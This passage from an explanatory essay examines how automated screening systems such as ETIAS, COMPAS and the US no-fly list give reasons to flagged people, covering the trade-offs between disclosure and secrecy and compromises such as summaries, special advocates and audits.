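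Reviewers in a central unit at Frontex first check whether a database record belongs to the applicant, which should clear up many cases like Ramirez's. If the match stands, or if a screening rule flagged the applicant, a national unit decides. The 2018 ETIAS regulation forbids the national unit to refuse someone automatically because of a screening rule and requires it to assess each case individually.

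The screening rules are harder for an applicant to contest than a database match. The regulation lists age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation among the facts an indicator may combine, but bans indicators based on information that reveals race or ethnic origin. Statewatch reports that ETIAS's fundamental rights board sees a conflict between these provisions. The board gives the example of Detroit, where about 80% of residents are African-American, so a rule that singles out the city could discriminate by race even if the software has no data on anyone's race. An applicant from Detroit could raise this objection only if they knew the rule mentioned their city.

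Under the regulation, a refusal must state which of the listed grounds applies, such as a security risk or an invalid travel document, and tell the applicant how to appeal. The appeal goes to the authorities of the country that refused. But someone who reads only "security risk" can't tell whether the software confused them with a criminal or a screening rule flagged them for their job and city. They would need proof of identity to contest a mistaken match, and facts about their trip to contest a flag from the rule.

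The advisory rights board issued guidance on this problem in November 2025. According to *Protecting Applicants’ Rights Ahead of ETIAS Launch* (Riehle, 2025), the guidance calls for clear reasons, access to files, and transparency when a decision relies on sensitive data or algorithmic profiling. Combined with the passenger-data ruling, this suggests that authorities should at least tell a refused applicant whether a database or a screening rule raised the concern, and what the concern was, though they need not reveal every indicator.

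Much of the preparation is unfinished. In a report covering April to September 2025, cited by Statewatch, Frontex warned of a growing risk that the data protection assessment and privacy notices would not be ready. Frontex blamed legal questions that the European Commission had not resolved. Ligue des droits humains has also brought a new case over whether Belgium's broad definition of a security risk respects the rule that authorities may process data only for specified purposes.

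How ETIAS will use AI is also unclear. Statewatch reports that the agency building the system would allow AI, and that the AI Act exempts EU databases until the end of 2030 if they are in operation before 2 August 2027. If ETIAS starts after that date, it may miss the exemption, so its delays could give applicants stronger rights.

### Scores and watchlists in the United States

US lenders must state their main reasons for refusing credit, but no similar rule covers all threat scores. People whom the government flags mostly rely on the constitutional right to due process, which requires fair procedures before the state takes away their liberty.

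The best-known case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting but denied taking part in it. COMPAS rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score because the company behind COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret.

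The court ruled against him because he could check the answers and criminal records that had gone into the score, and the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But it required future reports to warn judges about the tool's limits, including the secret weighting of factors and concerns about its treatment of minorities. Such a warning doesn't show a judge what might be wrong with a particular score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case.

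Checking the answers for typing errors has some value, but Loomis couldn't tell which errors might have changed his rating. The Court of Justice's approach in *Dun & Bradstreet* would deal with this better. It also lets a company keep its formula from the public, but the person gets an explanation of how the data led to the result, and a judge or authority can inspect the secret part.

The US no-fly list bars people from boarding aircraft. A person is either on the list or not, with no numerical score. For years the government would neither confirm nor deny that somebody was on it. Travellers could complain to a redress office at the Department of Homeland Security, but the reply didn't tell them whether they were listed or why.

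In 2014 a federal judge in Oregon found this procedure unconstitutional. The government then agreed to tell US citizens and permanent residents it had stopped from flying whether they were on the list, and to give an unclassified summary of the reasons where possible. They could reply before a senior official made the final decision. The government sometimes gives only part of its reasons, or none, but a federal appeals court upheld the new procedure in 2019 for the people who had challenged it.

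The government doesn't always tell people why they were on the list, even when it removes them. Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, sued over his listing, and the government removed him in 2016 without telling him why it had listed him. It then argued that his lawsuit left nothing to decide. The Supreme Court disagreed in 2024, because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back on the list for the same reasons.

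### What disclosure gives away

There can be good reasons for secrecy. A full explanation may help the flagged person avoid detection, reveal that the authorities are watching them, or expose other people. If the police tell a violent man why they rated him dangerous, he may work out what his partner told them.

The risk depends on what exactly the person learns:

| Information | Use to an innocent person | Use to an adversary |
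|---|---|---|
| Software scored the case | Can start a challenge | Little, if the system is publicly known |
| Personal data in the file | Can correct mistakes | May reveal an informant or surveillance |
| The watchlist entry that matched | Can prove to be someone else | Learns that the authorities know about them |
| The deciding reason | Can provide an innocent explanation | Learns which behaviour to change |
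| Exact weights and thresholds | Can recalculate the score | Can plan how to stay below the threshold |

The first and last rows are the easiest to settle. Notice helps innocent people a great deal and reveals little. Disclosing exact weights reveals a lot, and few non-experts benefit from it.

Adversaries can learn from results even without explanations. Suppose a bank blocks transfers above a secret limit between €0 and €1,000. Each attempt at the middle of the remaining range halves it, so someone with enough accounts needs about ten attempts to find the limit to within €1. A counterfactual such as "a transfer of €640 would have gone through" can make those attempts unnecessary. Limiting how many explanations one person can get would slow adversaries down while still keeping other customers informed.

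Groups can also test a screening system to learn which of their members it flags. If it flags each member of a five-person group with an independent probability of 60%, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The group could send everyone on harmless trips first, then choose someone who wasn't flagged for the attack. Samidh Chakrabarti and Aaron Strauss, then students at MIT, described this weakness in US airline screening in 2002. Keeping the criteria secret doesn't prevent such testing, but random checks help because passing once no longer guarantees passing again.

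Secrecy works best when an adversary can easily change the behaviour that raised the alarm, can't easily test the system and doesn't already know the rule. It adds little protection when the alarm is based on evidence that is hard to fake, such as a fingerprint match.

### What secrecy hides

Secrecy also hides mistakes. In 2004 an FBI agent accidentally put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, on the no-fly list by filling in a form the opposite way from its instructions. Police handcuffed her at San Francisco airport in January 2005. The government fought her lawsuit for years, citing state secrets among other grounds, although revealing the agent's error would not have helped terrorists. The agent learned of his mistake only when he testified in 2013.

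On the earlier scale, a wrongful refusal counts as 20 units of harm and a missed threat as 50. Suppose an agency refuses 100 people a month, 30 of them wrongly, and giving reasons would let half of those 30 clear their names. That would avoid 15 × 20 = 300 units of harm a month, equal to six missed threats. Giving reasons would therefore reduce total harm if it let fewer than six extra threats through each month.

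If a missed threat counts as 50,000 instead, because it could be a bomb on an aircraft, one more missed threat every 14 years would cancel the benefit. So it is reasonable to allow more secrecy about terrorism than about card fraud. But the agency's estimate of how much disclosure would help adversaries is usually secret, and the agency has an interest in making it high, which is a good reason to let somebody else decide what stays secret.

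### Ways to disclose part of the case

The simplest compromise is a summary that gives the substance of the accusation but not its source. The Court of Justice required at least this in 2013, in the case of a French-Algerian man whom the UK had refused entry on security grounds. The authorities could withhold evidence if revealing it would harm security, but they had to tell him the essence of the grounds. A specific summary, such as "you met a member of this group in Lisbon in May", may let an innocent person prove that they were elsewhere, which a general one, such as "you are a threat to security", does not.

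Closed review lets a judge or authority see the whole file while the flagged person sees only part of it or nothing. The reviewer can check whether a form matches the decision it was meant to record, which could have caught the mistake about Ibrahim. But the reviewer may not know that the flagged person has an alibi or shares a name with the real suspect, and can't ask the person without revealing what is in the file.

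Some countries therefore appoint lawyers with security clearance to argue for the person in closed hearings. In the UK these lawyers, called special advocates, can challenge weak evidence and press for more disclosure. But once they have seen the secret material, they generally can't discuss the case with the person unless the court permits it. A special advocate who reads about the meeting in Lisbon may be unable to ask the person about it. The arrangement works much better if the person has already received a useful summary and can tell the advocate about the alibi before the advocate sees the secret material.

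Independent audits can find patterns that no single case reveals, such as screening rules that mostly flag people from one ethnic group. The auditors can work in secret and publish only their overall findings. But audits can't replace individual appeals. Suppose a watchlist has 10,000 entries and 2% are wrong. A random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong entry, enough to show that the list has a problem. But it would include only about three of the 200 wrong entries, and the other roughly 197 people would still need a way to find out about the mistake and have it corrected.
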